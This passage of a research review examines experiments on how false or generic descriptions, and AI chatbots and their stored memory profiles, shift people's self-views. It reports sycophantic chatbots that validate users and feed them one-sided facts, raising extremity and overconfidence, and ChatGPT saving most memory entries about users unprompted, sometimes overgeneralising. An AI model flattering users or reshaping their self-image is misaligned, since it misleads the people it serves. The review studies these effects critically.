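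## Experiments with false or generic descriptions of a person

Psychologists have given people generic or false descriptions of themselves since the 1940s. The descriptions came from a test, a researcher or another person, whereas P6 gave up his own rating for an AI's. Before asking whether such a description changes people, we need to know whether they notice that anything is wrong with it.

### One sketch for a whole class

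In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment on 39 of his students. They took a personality test, and a week later each received a written personality sketch. Forer asked them to rate, from 0 to 5, how well it described them, and the average rating was about 4.3. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, most of which came from an astrology book.

One statement was "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you." Another was that the reader was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. The students weren't wrong to agree with these statements, which are true of most people, but they mistakenly thought the test had discovered something about them in particular. A chatbot could make the same impression by telling the woman with nine years in one job that she values her independence but also needs some security, a description that would fit her and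 nearly everyone she works with.

Other psychologists have repeated Forer's result many times. People usually rate a generic sketch as more accurate if they believe someone wrote it for them personally, and they accept flattering statements more readily than unflattering ones. The evidence is more mixed on whether the prestige of the source matters.

Because of this effect, a high accuracy rating is weak evidence without a comparison, such as the random persona in Yun and colleagues' study. Requiring the profile to rank values also helps. A sentence can credit a reader with both independence and security, but a ranking has to put one first, and some readers will find that the order doesn't fit them.

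### Answers people never gave

Forer's students had no record to check their sketch against. Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, psychologists at Lund University, gave people false information about a choice they had made seconds earlier, which was much easier to check.

In the 2005 experiment that made the method known, participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. Some justified their choice with details that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. When asked, most participants who had missed every switch said they would notice such a switch.

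Few people care much which of two strangers is better looking, so Johansson, Hall and Thomas Strandberg tested moral attitudes next. In a study published in 2012, they gave 160 volunteers a questionnaire on a clipboard, with 12 statements to agree or disagree with. Some of the statements were on a slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when a volunteer turned the page, uncovering two statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that a practice should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be allowed. The experimenter asked the volunteers to read these statements aloud and explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of the volunteers accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said.

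The group then used the method on Swedish voters before a general election, altering their answers to a political survey so that the total put each voter closer to the other side. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the false total. That total resembles a value profile more than any single answer does, because it summarizes a person's overall position. If someone accepts a few wrong answers, a wrong summary will seem to follow from them.

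People can accept a false version of their own answer even when they remember the original. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* tested whether forgetting explains this, using ratings of how sympathetic participants found someone. After the researchers confronted them with a false rating, the vast majority could still give their original one, and those who had missed the change remembered as well as those who had caught it. So a user who accepts a wrong line about herself may know what she would have said before reading it, but not compare the two.

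The effect also occurs with questions of fact. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed people a short film, asked what had happened in it, and used removable stickers to change some of their written answers. Most participants didn't notice the changes and went on to justify answers they hadn't given.

### When a false answer becomes a real one

Someone can fail to notice false feedback about her own earlier answers and still think what she thought before. In 2018 Strandberg and colleagues published two experiments on whether such feedback could change people's political attitudes, as Strandberg explained in PsyPost's *Experimentally manipulated changes to political attitude can last over time* (2018).

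In the first experiment, 140 people answered questions about political issues, and the researchers secretly switched some of their answers to the opposite side. In one condition participants only had to confirm the answers, and in the other they also had to give their reasons. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. They rated the same issues again later in the session and once more a week later.

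Participants' attitudes moved towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people replicated both results. Giving reasons likely has this effect because people who defend an answer come up with arguments for it, which they remember after the session. A chatbot that asks, "Why do you think independence matters so much to you?" would invite the woman to come up with such arguments.

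*Misinformation Alters Personality Assessment Scores* (Shapland, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments on questionnaires about the self. Participants filled in a questionnaire, received false feedback about their answers and completed it again 48 hours later. The feedback showed them higher or lower answers than they had given (Shapland and Pezdek, 2023, conference poster), so the method is close to choice blindness.

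In the first experiment, scores on an anxiety questionnaire rose or fell in line with the false feedback. People's answers about how anxious they generally feel changed about as much as their answers about how anxious they felt at the time, which is surprising if the general answers express a settled self-view. In the second experiment, which used a questionnaire about positive and negative feelings, false feedback moved the positive scores in both directions but only lowered the negative ones. Shapland found larger changes in both experiments when the feedback was flattering.

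These people may not have come to see themselves differently. Someone who believes she called herself calm on Monday may describe herself that way on Wednesday to be consistent, or because she trusts Monday's answer more than her present impression. A value profile could influence a user in the same way if the AI presented it as a summary of what the user had said. "You've told me that independence comes first" is harder to dispute than "I think independence comes first for you", because disputing it means disagreeing with oneself.

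### Scores that contradict a self-view

Choice blindness depends on people not noticing a contradiction, but most profiles contradict their readers openly. Psychologists study open contradiction by giving people discrepant feedback, which is information that conflicts with how they see themselves. In a typical experiment, people rate themselves, receive a score, and then rate themselves again.

*When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback* (Brotzeller, 2026) reports nine studies of this kind, which Brotzeller conducted with Mario Gollwitzer at the University of Munich. They published the first four in 2024, with 1,438 people in the main analyses. In one study, people recalled the last feedback they had received about themselves and said how much it had made them reconsider. In the others, people took a test. The last column of the table is calculated from the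 published regression results, for a discrepancy of typical size.

| Topic | People | Source of the feedback | Extra change when the feedback was worse than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything they remembered | 239 | Everyday life | 0.94 on a 6-point scale (intention to reconsider) |
| Spatial thinking | 373 | Invented test scores | 0.30 on a 9-point scale |
| Reading emotions from photographs of eyes | 373 | Real test scores | 0.32 on a 9-point scale |
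| The same skill, described as trainable or not | 453 | Real test scores | 0.76 on a 9-point scale |

In all four studies, people changed more, on average, when the feedback was further from what they had thought. The study with invented scores provides the best evidence because the feedback was randomly assigned. The false scores differed from people's self-ratings by about 5 or 20 percentage points, and the bigger gap produced 0.36 of a point more change. The size of the gap and its direction each explained only 5% to 6% of the variation in how much people changed.

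Brotzeller counted change in either direction, so a woman whose rating moved away from her score counted as much as one whose rating moved towards it. On the 9-point scale, a gap of 5 percentage points is about 0.4 of a point. People who received that feedback changed their ratings by roughly 0.6 of a point, more than if they had simply adopted the score. Some of this change must be random variation in people's answers, but the study had no group without feedback to show how much. Random variation can't explain the difference between randomly assigned groups, but it could inflate the results in the two studies with real scores. Someone who carelessly overrates herself is likely to get a disappointing score and to rate herself lower the second time, whatever the score was.

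Psychologists disagree about whether bad news changes people more than good news. Worse-than-expected feedback had the larger effect in eight of Brotzeller's nine studies, but most earlier research, including Shapland's, found the opposite. One theory is that people attend to bad news when they can still improve and protect themselves from it when they can't. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer tested this in the fourth study by telling people that training would or wouldn't help, but this made no difference. They suggest that people may give more weight to whichever kind of feedback is more informative, such as criticism from someone who usually praises.

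It is also hard to say what would count as bad news about a person's values. Brotzeller mentions a teacher who hears that she is lenient, which may please her unless she has an unruly class. The woman in our example might be delighted to read that she cares less about security than she thought, or she might wonder whether she had wasted nine years.

The bigger obstacle to applying these results to values is that they concern abilities. In another of Brotzeller's studies, 592 people rated how well they could estimate the weight of objects and animals, then took a test and saw their real score. The score differed from their self-rating by 25 points out of 100 on average, and they changed their rating by 15. In the earlier illustration, the invented person moved only 20% of the way towards her profile. But few people have thought much about how well they estimate weights, and the test gave them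 good evidence, so most of their change was probably learning. The people who received invented scores for spatial thinking also changed their ratings, though they had learned nothing true. With estimation, at least, researchers can use the correct answers to tell these cases apart.

### Whether people were just being helpful

Asking people to rate themselves before and after they see a score can produce demand effects, because the purpose is easy to guess. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer tested for these effects, first in the weight-estimation study, by telling people different things about what the researchers expected.

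| What participants read | People | Believed the researchers expected change | Average change (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People adapt their self-ratings to feedback | 199 | 162 | 14.1 |
| People don't adapt their self-ratings | 200 | 133 | 15.5 |
| Nothing about expectations | 193 | 151 | 16.6 |

The differences in average change are small enough to be due to chance, and they are in the opposite direction from what a demand effect would produce. However, two thirds of the people who had read that no change was expected didn't believe it. This makes the study a weaker test than it seems, though the results were similar when the researchers grouped people by what they believed.

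A second study, with 365 people and a test of visual memory, used a longer and blunter message, and this time most people understood it. On a 6-point scale of how strongly they thought the researchers expected bigger gaps to produce more change, the two groups averaged 5.2 and 2.9. Yet the size of the gap predicted change equally well in both groups, and accounted for a third of the differences in how much people changed. The researchers' perceived expectations affected only the few participants who said they had strongly wanted to prove the researchers right or wrong.

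So participants weren't simply trying to please the researchers, but they may have felt another kind of pressure. Someone who has just seen a score of 40% might feel foolish repeating a self-rating of 80%, whatever the researchers expect. *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* describes one way to reduce social pressure, by having a bogus computer program give the false feedback. As the title indicates, the 80 participants' reports of their symptoms could still get worse.

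### Answering back and thinking it over

In the experiments so far, people had little chance to argue. Swann and Hill suspected in 1982 that this was why researchers easily changed people's self-views in the laboratory, while those who tried it in everyday life often struggled. They recruited students who saw themselves as either dominant or submissive. Someone secretly working for the researchers told each student that they seemed to be the opposite. Only some of the students could then interact with this person again.

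Students who had a chance to respond used it to show that the description was wrong. Dominant students, for instance, became more forceful. The self-ratings of students who could respond hardly changed afterwards, while those who could not respond moved their self-ratings towards the false description. *The self and identity negotiation* (Swann, 2016) argues that people protect their self-views throughout their lives by seeking out spouses, employers and others who see them as they see themselves, even when the shared view is unflattering. A woman who is surprised by her profile can ask her sister about it, and her sister will often support the old self-view.

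This suggests that a user is safer if she engages with a profile than if she just reads it, but Brotzeller's studies of reflection suggest the opposite. In five of them, a total of 2,422 participants reported how much they had thought about their feedback, and those who had thought more also changed more. Each extra point of reflection, on a scale from 0 to 5, was associated with 0.15 points more change on a scale from 0 to 8. The link was stronger after disappointing feedback (0.22) than after pleasant feedback (0.07). Three of these five samples also supplied data for the studies described above, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

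People who change their minds may remember having thought harder, so Brotzeller, Gollwitzer and Gideon Spägele also ran an experiment. They had 1,149 people rate their "procedural thinking" and then solve puzzles, such as working out which way a gear wheel would turn, with feedback after each one. Half of the participants then spent a few minutes answering questions about their thoughts, feelings and insights, while the others memorised lists of nouns.

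People who reflected changed their self-ratings by 0.76 of a point on a 6-point scale, and people who memorised nouns by 0.64. The difference is 0.17 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.28). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who reflected would have changed more only about 55% of the time. This time it made no difference whether the feedback was better or worse than expected.

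Even this small effect has more than one explanation. There was no group that did neither task, so reflection may have increased change or memorising may have reduced it. The second group also had to remember a list of nouns while rating themselves again, which would make it tempting to repeat the earlier rating. Asking people what insights they had gained also implies that there were some to gain. Brotzeller argues against such a demand effect because the two groups didn't differ in how willing they said they were to adapt their self-view.

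One of several possible explanations for the difference between these findings and Swann and Hill's is that the students and the puzzle-solvers had different evidence to draw on. A student who thinks of herself as dominant has years of memories to support that view, and taking charge of the conversation gives her another. The puzzle-solvers had just met the term "procedural thinking" and had mostly a series of right and wrong answers to reflect on. Hixon and Swann's experiment fits this explanation, since the women who became less receptive to flattery after thinking about themselves also had an established self-view.

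Alternatively, people may move towards whichever side they argue for. Swann and Hill's students argued against the false description and kept their self-view. Strandberg's participants argued for the false answer, believing it was theirs, and moved towards it. Brotzeller didn't tell people to take either side, and found no difference between the groups in signs that reflection had led people to dismiss the feedback.

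If this is right, the advice to "reflect on your profile" is too vague to protect users. It could mean looking for reasons why a line is true or why it is false, and a user who does only one of these may end up believing the conclusion she tried to support. Researchers could test this by giving people true or false descriptions of their values and randomly assigning them to argue for the description, argue against it, or do both. The most useful instruction would make people reject false descriptions without also making them reject true ones, but none of the experiments here measured both effects.

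### How long a change lasts

Brotzeller's participants rated themselves again within minutes, so those studies can't show whether any change in self-view lasted until the next day. Shapland's follow-up came after two days and Strandberg's after a week. Brotzeller also describes two experiments by other groups with longer follow-ups. In one, part of the change from positive feedback lasted two weeks. In the other, people gave a speech in front of expert judges, and part of the effect of the judges' feedback remained several months later. People may forget a line in a chatbot's memory summary more easily than a speech like that.

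A false description can still affect how people see themselves after they learn that it is false. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) recount an experiment from 1975 in which Lee Ross and colleagues told people, at random, that they had done better than, worse than or about as well as the average student on an unfamiliar task. Even after the researchers admitted that they had made up the scores, participants' opinions of their own ability leaned towards those scores. A fuller explanation, which warned people that an impression can persist after the evidence for it is discredited, removed most of the effect.

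The participants had probably thought of reasons for their score by then, and the admission did not disprove those reasons. Similarly, if a user has already explained to herself why she must be someone who puts independence first, that explanation will still seem convincing after she deletes the wrong line from her profile.

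## Experiments on whether algorithms and chatbots change how people see themselves

The false descriptions in those experiments came from people, tests or doctored questionnaires. An algorithm might have more influence, because users may think it draws on data they can't see, or it might have less, because they may regard it as just a program. Psychologists began studying this with advertisements and body sensors, before chatbots became common.

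### Labels from advertisements and sensors

If a person browses for camping stoves, then sees adverts for tents and knows that her browsing triggered them, she can work out what the advertiser thinks she is like. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) argued in *An Audience of One* that such an advert works as an implied label, and tested the idea in four studies.

In one experiment, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving a targeted advert for a "green" product, according to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*. Adverts changed how people saw themselves only when they knew the adverts were based on their own browsing, and not when the adverts were aimed at their demographic group or at nobody in particular. In The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, the researchers compare this with a classic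 study in which people who were called charitable after a donation became more likely to donate again.

The effect also depended on at least moderately accurate targeting. One advert won't convince someone who never thinks about the environment that she is an environmentalist, but it might lead someone with a mild interest to see herself as one. A chatbot's profile can easily exaggerate a user's values in the same way, because it starts from things the user really said. The woman who stayed in her job for nine years did ask about freelancing three times, which makes "you value independence" more believable.

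Brotzeller's finding that bigger gaps produce more change seems to conflict with this, but the invented gaps in that research were fairly small. Both results could be right if descriptions further from a person's self-view change it more, until the person stops believing them.

A sensor has a different advantage because it measures something people can't observe in themselves. People sweat slightly when they are excited or stressed, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measures this conductivity. Depending on the group, the system described high readings as a sign of being "alert and engaged" or "stressed", or gave no interpretation.

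People's judgements of their own emotions changed with the label. Participants described ways to test whether the system was right but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their feelings. In a separate survey of 188 people, many expected such devices to measure emotions objectively.

According to Vazire's model, people should know their inner states better than anyone else does, so it is surprising that a label could shift their judgements of those states. But the experiment can't show whether the label changed what people felt or only how they described it. Someone who reads that she is stressed may start to feel stressed, and the label would then be correct by the time she agreed with it.

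### Belief in an invented prediction

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI with two older ways of describing people, astrology and personality tests. In the study, 238 people entered their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played an investment game with $10,000 of virtual money. Each person then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on their birth details, their test results and an AI's analysis of their play.

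The researchers had written all the predictions in advance. Half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half that they were impulsive and would do worse. All participants rated how valid, personal to them, reliable and useful each prediction was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the validity ratings for women with a bachelor's degree, the statistical model's reference group, calculated from the published estimates.

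| Supposed source | Flattering prediction | Unflattering prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.10 | 3.91 |
| Personality type | 5.17 | 3.98 |
| Astrology | 4.44 | 3.25 |

The second column is based on the assumption that an unflattering prediction reduced belief by 1.19 points for every source, since Lee and colleagues found no sign that the reduction differed between sources. Participants believed the AI more than astrology, but no more than a Myers-Briggs-style personality test. Those who received an unflattering prediction from the AI were close to neutral about it, as the midpoint of the scale is 4. Participants readily believed invented AI predictions mainly when they were flattering, much as people do with generic personality sketches.

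Lee and colleagues emphasise that people who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's, which they call "rational superstition". But this correlation could also arise because all three predictions made nearly the same claim about the same person, with a different introduction. A man who considers himself a rational investor would agree with it each time, whatever he thought of horoscopes. People with more paranormal beliefs also gave the AI's prediction higher ratings, which is better evidence for the paper's interpretation. The estimated difference in ratings between the lowest and highest scorers on the paranormal scale was about 1.6 points. People with a more analytical style of thinking did not clearly give lower ratings.

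The participants reported whether they believed a prediction, not whether it changed how they saw themselves. Someone can rate "you are a rational investor" a 5 because she has always seen herself that way.

### A chat that moved people towards the AI

In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how people saw themselves before and after using a chatbot, to test whether they would come to see themselves as more like it. The chatbot never showed anyone a profile.

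The data came from 92 Americans, who rated themselves on 20 traits with a slider from 0% (not at all) to 100% (extremely). Twelve of the traits were desirable, such as generous, cheerful and loyal, and eight were undesirable, such as selfish, cranky and vain. The researchers deliberately chose traits that were likely to change in a short interaction, so the results may overstate how easily self-views change in general.

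Each person then chatted with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 5 to 15 minutes, with an average of nine. Li and colleagues randomly gave half of the participants a list of personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, and the other half a list of impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Afterwards, everyone rated themselves on the 20 traits again.

To find out what GPT-4o was "like", the researchers had it rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the answers. They then measured each person's distance from the AI by adding up the differences between the two sets of ratings, ignoring whether each difference was positive or negative:

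distance = |person's rating of trait 1 − AI's rating of trait 1| + … + |person's rating of trait 20 − AI's rating of trait 20|

Here is an invented case with two traits, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Cheerful | Stingy | Distance from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| Person before the chat | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Person after the chat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

The distance has fallen by 0.2, and Li and colleagues call this decrease the degree of alignment. A person whose self-rating for cheerful went from 0.95 to 0.85 would also have moved closer to the AI's rating, by seeing herself as less cheerful. With 20 traits, the largest possible distance is 20.

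| Topics | Distance before | Distance after | Average move towards the AI, per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.19 | 3.83 | 1.8 points out of 100 |
| Impersonal | 4.55 | 4.38 | 0.8 points out of 100 |

The last column is calculated from the distances. Li and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22 standard deviations for the personal topics and 0.09 for the impersonal ones. They also report 0.51 for everyone together. That figure looks much larger because it compares the average move with how much the moves varied, rather than with how much people differed in their distance from the AI.

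People's ratings also changed considerably for reasons unrelated to the AI. On average, a person's second rating of a trait differed from the first by 7.8 points in either direction, while the net move towards the AI was about 1.3 points. Of the 46 people who had discussed personal topics, 33 said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues infer that most people were unaware of the alignment, but the shifts were so small that many of the 33 may not have changed how they saw themselves.

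### Other explanations for the shift

The experiment had no group that rated themselves twice without chatting. Li and colleagues use the impersonal topics as a partial substitute, arguing that if people drifted towards the AI just because they answered the same questions again, both groups would have drifted. They report no significant change in the impersonal group, with a p-value of 0.28. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if nothing was going on.)

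But that figure includes a correction that multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, which seems to be six. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.046, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold. So the impersonal group may well have drifted too, about half as far.

The random assignment therefore supports an effect of 1.0 point per trait, the difference between the groups, which is smaller than the headline result. Li and colleagues find this difference significant (p = 0.026) after adjusting for the number of turns in each conversation. The adjustment is questionable because the topic could affect how long people chat. A rough calculation from the published averages, without the adjustment, gives a plausible range of about 0 to 2 points.

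Regression to the mean wouldn't by itself bring people's ratings closer to the AI's on average if their ratings were equally noisy both times. Someone who rates herself unusually stingy one day, partly by accident, will probably give a more ordinary rating the next time. People who started far from the AI would therefore tend to move closer, but those who started close by accident would tend to move away, leaving the average distance unchanged. Regression would matter if people used the sliders more carefully the second time, but that should have affected both groups.

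Li and colleagues found no significant relationship between how far people started from the AI and how far they moved. This counts against regression to the mean. It also counts slightly against the idea that the AI pulled people towards it, since one might expect a stronger pull on people who started further away. With 92 people, however, the study could easily have missed such a relationship.

A more serious alternative explanation is that people simply came to think better of themselves. GPT-4o gave itself more flattering ratings than the average participant gave themselves on 16 of the 20 traits, so a shift towards the AI on those traits was also a shift towards a more flattering self-image. Participants' average self-ratings fell on all eight undesirable traits, by about 6 points each for cranky, hot-tempered and stingy. The other four of the 20 traits are more informative, because the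 average participant had to rate themselves less favourably on them to move towards the AI.

| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | Away from the AI |
| Organized | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | Away from the AI |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | Towards the AI |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | Towards the AI |

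The results were about even, with only small changes in either direction. These averages combine both groups, so they can hide what individuals did. A better test would check whether each person's ratings that were already more flattering than the AI's came down. Li and colleagues don't report this.

The topics could also have produced the difference between the groups without the AI. The personal list asked people about their most treasured memory, an accomplishment they were proud of and the best gift they ever received. Someone who spends nine minutes answering these questions in a diary may also feel warmer and less cranky afterwards.

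Li and colleagues report that participants accurately perceived the AI's traits, since their average ratings of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with GPT-4o's ratings of itself. This is weak evidence that people picked up anything specific to GPT-4o, because its ratings of itself also correlated at about 0.9 with participants' average ratings of themselves before they talked to it. Any list that mixes good and bad traits will produce correlations this high as long as everyone rates the good traits highly.

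The study also reports that people who discussed personal topics became more alike, with the average distance between two of them falling from 5.32 to 5.07. The statistical test treats all 1,035 possible pairs as independent, although they come from only 46 people, so the result looks far more certain than it is. People would also become more alike if everyone moved towards the same flattering self-image.

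People whose views of themselves moved further towards the AI enjoyed the conversation more, which Li and colleagues attribute to a sense of shared experience. But the enjoyment may instead have caused the shift, by putting people in a good mood and leading them to rate themselves more kindly.

To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to discuss the same topics with either a cheerful chatbot or an irritable one. If people adopt the traits of whatever they talk to, those assigned to the irritable chatbot should come to see themselves as more irritable. Li and colleagues used only GPT-4o's default personality, and they advise caution about applying their findings to other personalities. They also tested people only once, right after a single chat, and say the change is probably short-term but might accumulate with repeated use.

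A shift like this could make a value profile look more accurate than it is. Suppose a user chats with an AI for a month, and then she and the AI separately fill in a questionnaire about her values. If she has come to see herself as more like the AI, and the AI gives its own typical answers where it lacks evidence about her, their answers will agree more closely even if the AI has learned nothing about her. A shift of one or two points out of 100 would hardly matter, but the effect would be more serious if shifts added up over hundreds of chats, which nobody in this experiment had.

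### Chatbots that take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, on sycophantic chatbots, which agree with users and validate them too readily. The research included a comparison with an unrelated chat. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in more detail in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

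In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, another with a chatbot instructed to question them, and a third with a chatbot given no special instructions. The remaining participants talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 with 1,019 people, and the topics were abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

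People became more extreme in their political views and more certain of them after talking to the agreeable chatbot, and less extreme and less certain after talking to the disagreeable one. The agreeable chatbot also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy.

Only this last result concerns self-concept. It is odd because the participants had been discussing politics, and agreement about gun control is no evidence of a person's intelligence. The researchers assigned people to chatbots at random, so the groups should have been about equally intelligent and empathetic. A difference between their self-ratings must therefore come from the conversations. Neither the paper's abstract nor Hedrih gives the size of the effect, so it may be as slight as the shift in Li's study.

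The result also makes the mundane explanation of Li's findings more plausible. If an agreeable chatbot can improve people's opinion of themselves during a political discussion, GPT-4o might have done the same when Li's participants told it about their treasured memories. Their self-ratings would then have moved towards the AI's ratings only because those were flattering too.

In a third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some agreeable chatbots supplied facts on the user's side and others only offered validation. People became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, and their enjoyment came mainly from the validation. The same might be true of a value profile. "You're clearly an independent person" is pleasant to read, but a profile that lists a user's three questions about freelancing and leaves out her questions about pensions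 may do more to change her mind.

Users may not notice that the selection is one-sided. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds to take a side. Tech Policy Press' *What research says about AI sycophancy* summarises other research in which sycophantic replies made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants also considered those replies more trustworthy. So a user who judges a profile by how fair it feels could trust the version that agrees with her most, and this risk grows if assistants become more sycophantic as they store more about their users.

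### Putting on a face for the machine

An AI can also change how people describe themselves without changing what they believe. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought an AI would assess them, for instance as job applicants, presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional than people who expected a human assessor. The researchers attribute this to a common belief that AI systems value analytical qualities most.

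An applicant may write "I always start from the data" while knowing that she goes with her gut. This changes the text from which an AI would infer her profile without changing her self-concept. If the profile then describes her as a careful analyst, she can recognise the mistake and explain it. In Li's study, by contrast, people gave different answers about themselves after the conversation, and most hadn't noticed any change.

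This creates a problem for studies that validate profiles against questionnaires. If people believe that an AI will evaluate both their chats and their questionnaire, they may exaggerate their analytical side in both. The profile would then match the questionnaire because both reflect the same exaggeration. A researcher could check for this by having participants answer again, knowing that no AI will see their answers. A participant who returns to her earlier self-description was probably adjusting her answers for the AI, while one who doesn't may have started to believe what she wrote.

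People can come to see themselves the way they present themselves, at least when the audience is human. The psychologist Dianne Tice reported in 1992 that people who acted out a trait in public came to see themselves as having it more than people who acted it out anonymously did. So a user who spends a year polishing job applications with ChatGPT might at first give it a misleading picture of herself and then grow into that picture. But the studies of AI assessment concern how people present themselves to an assessor, and a person asking a chatbot for bands like Nirvana probably doesn't feel assessed.

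### The missing comparison

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to see an accurate AI profile of themselves, a false one or none, and then questioned them again weeks later. Lee and colleagues used invented predictions without accurate ones for comparison, and didn't measure self-views before and after. Li and colleagues measured self-views twice but showed people no profile. In Rathje's experiments, the chatbots gave opinions about politics, not about the user.

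Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. In Li's study, the average change in distance differed between the two groups by about 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers need about 100 people in each group, but Li and colleagues had 46. If the true effect is half as big, they need about 400 in each group. Comparing accurate profiles with false ones could take even more people, because if both kinds change how people see themselves, the difference between the two effects may be smaller than either.

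## What is known from assistants in everyday use

Researchers haven't yet randomly assigned people to see true or false AI profiles of themselves, but hundreds of millions of people use assistants that build such profiles. Users' chat histories show what the assistants store and how people respond to it. These histories usually lack a self-report from before the profile existed, so they are better evidence of where a profile came from than of whether it changed the user.

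### What ChatGPT stored

Dash and colleagues studied the histories of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the US and Europe, who had requested and donated copies of their data. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in total. ChatGPT calls a separate tool whenever it saves a memory, so the researchers could recover each entry along with the message that triggered it.

Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with a word like "remember", "store" or "forget". ChatGPT created the other 96% without any request that the researchers could detect. The search terms listed in the paper are all English, although 30 of the 65 people mainly used other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. This probably made little difference. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowed for misspellings, and still found no request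 behind 95% of 7,051 entries from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

But someone who writes "I'm vegetarian, so no more chicken recipes" probably wants ChatGPT to remember it, and both studies would count the entry as unprompted. The 96% measures how often ChatGPT acted without an explicit command, which can include times when it did what the user wanted.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for psychological information in the entries. It found some in 52% of them, mostly about what people wanted.

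| Type of psychological information | Share of the psychological entries |
|---|---|
| Desires, including preferences and goals | 73% |
| Intentions | 16% |
| Emotions | 14% |
| Beliefs, including self-concept and values | 11% |
| Knowledge | 7% |
| Perceptions and experiences | 7% |
| Understanding of non-literal language | 2% |

An entry could belong to more than one type. Values come under beliefs, which made up about 6% of all entries (11% of 52%), or roughly 120, and some of these concerned beliefs other than values. Some entries about desires also hint at values, but often vaguely. One recorded that the user had a strong desire to make meaningful changes in his life, without specifying the changes. Anyone building a value profile from these memories would have to infer most of it.

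### Faithful to the chat but wrong about the person

According to the paper's abstract, 84% of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This figure is the average share of each memory's words that also appeared in the user's messages.

| Text compared with the entry | Average share of words that matched |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered the entry | 47% |
| The user's messages in that conversation up to then | 63% |
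| The same messages plus earlier memories from the conversation | 70% |
| The user's whole history, including earlier memories | 84% |

So 84% is the average overlap, not the share of entries that are correct. The overlap also grows with the amount of text, because a longer text contains more distinct words. For example, ChatGPT saved the entry "User likes Nirvana" after someone asked for bands like Nirvana. Only one of the entry's three words appears in the request. If the text also included an earlier memory that said "User likes jazz", all three words would match, although the user had said nothing more about Nirvana.

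To take meaning into account, Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o read each entry with the user's history and rate how well the history supported it. It judged that users had stated 77% of the entries directly or in other words, that 14% followed logically from what they said, and that 9% had weak support or none. It rated the Nirvana entry as weakly supported. Some entries rated as unsupported may have had support in uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't access. Two researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with its ratings about 94% of the time.

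This is a good test for over-inference, but an entry can pass it and still be wrong about the person. Zaman and Hoque, who changed identifying details in their examples, describe an entry saying that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low evening fever. The entry may have been true that day and false a month later. They argue that ChatGPT turns temporary complaints into permanent traits, but they support this with examples rather than a count, so it's unclear how often it happens.

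Users can also be wrong about themselves. If the father who accepts every evening meeting tells ChatGPT that his family comes first, and ChatGPT saves "User puts his family first", the entry would get the highest possible grounding rating even if he is wrong, because grounding measures whether ChatGPT recorded what he said.

A profile can mislead even if every line in it is true. Schneier's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who in 2025 got ChatGPT to print its profile of him. It described him as an avid birdwatcher "with a particular fondness for pelicans". Willison didn't dispute this, but he pointed out that he had other interests. Overemphasis like this is especially serious in a profile of values, which is supposed to show what matters more and less to the user. Someone who discusses her job with ChatGPT and her family with her sister will leave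 a record in which work seems to come first.

### What users can see, correct and delete

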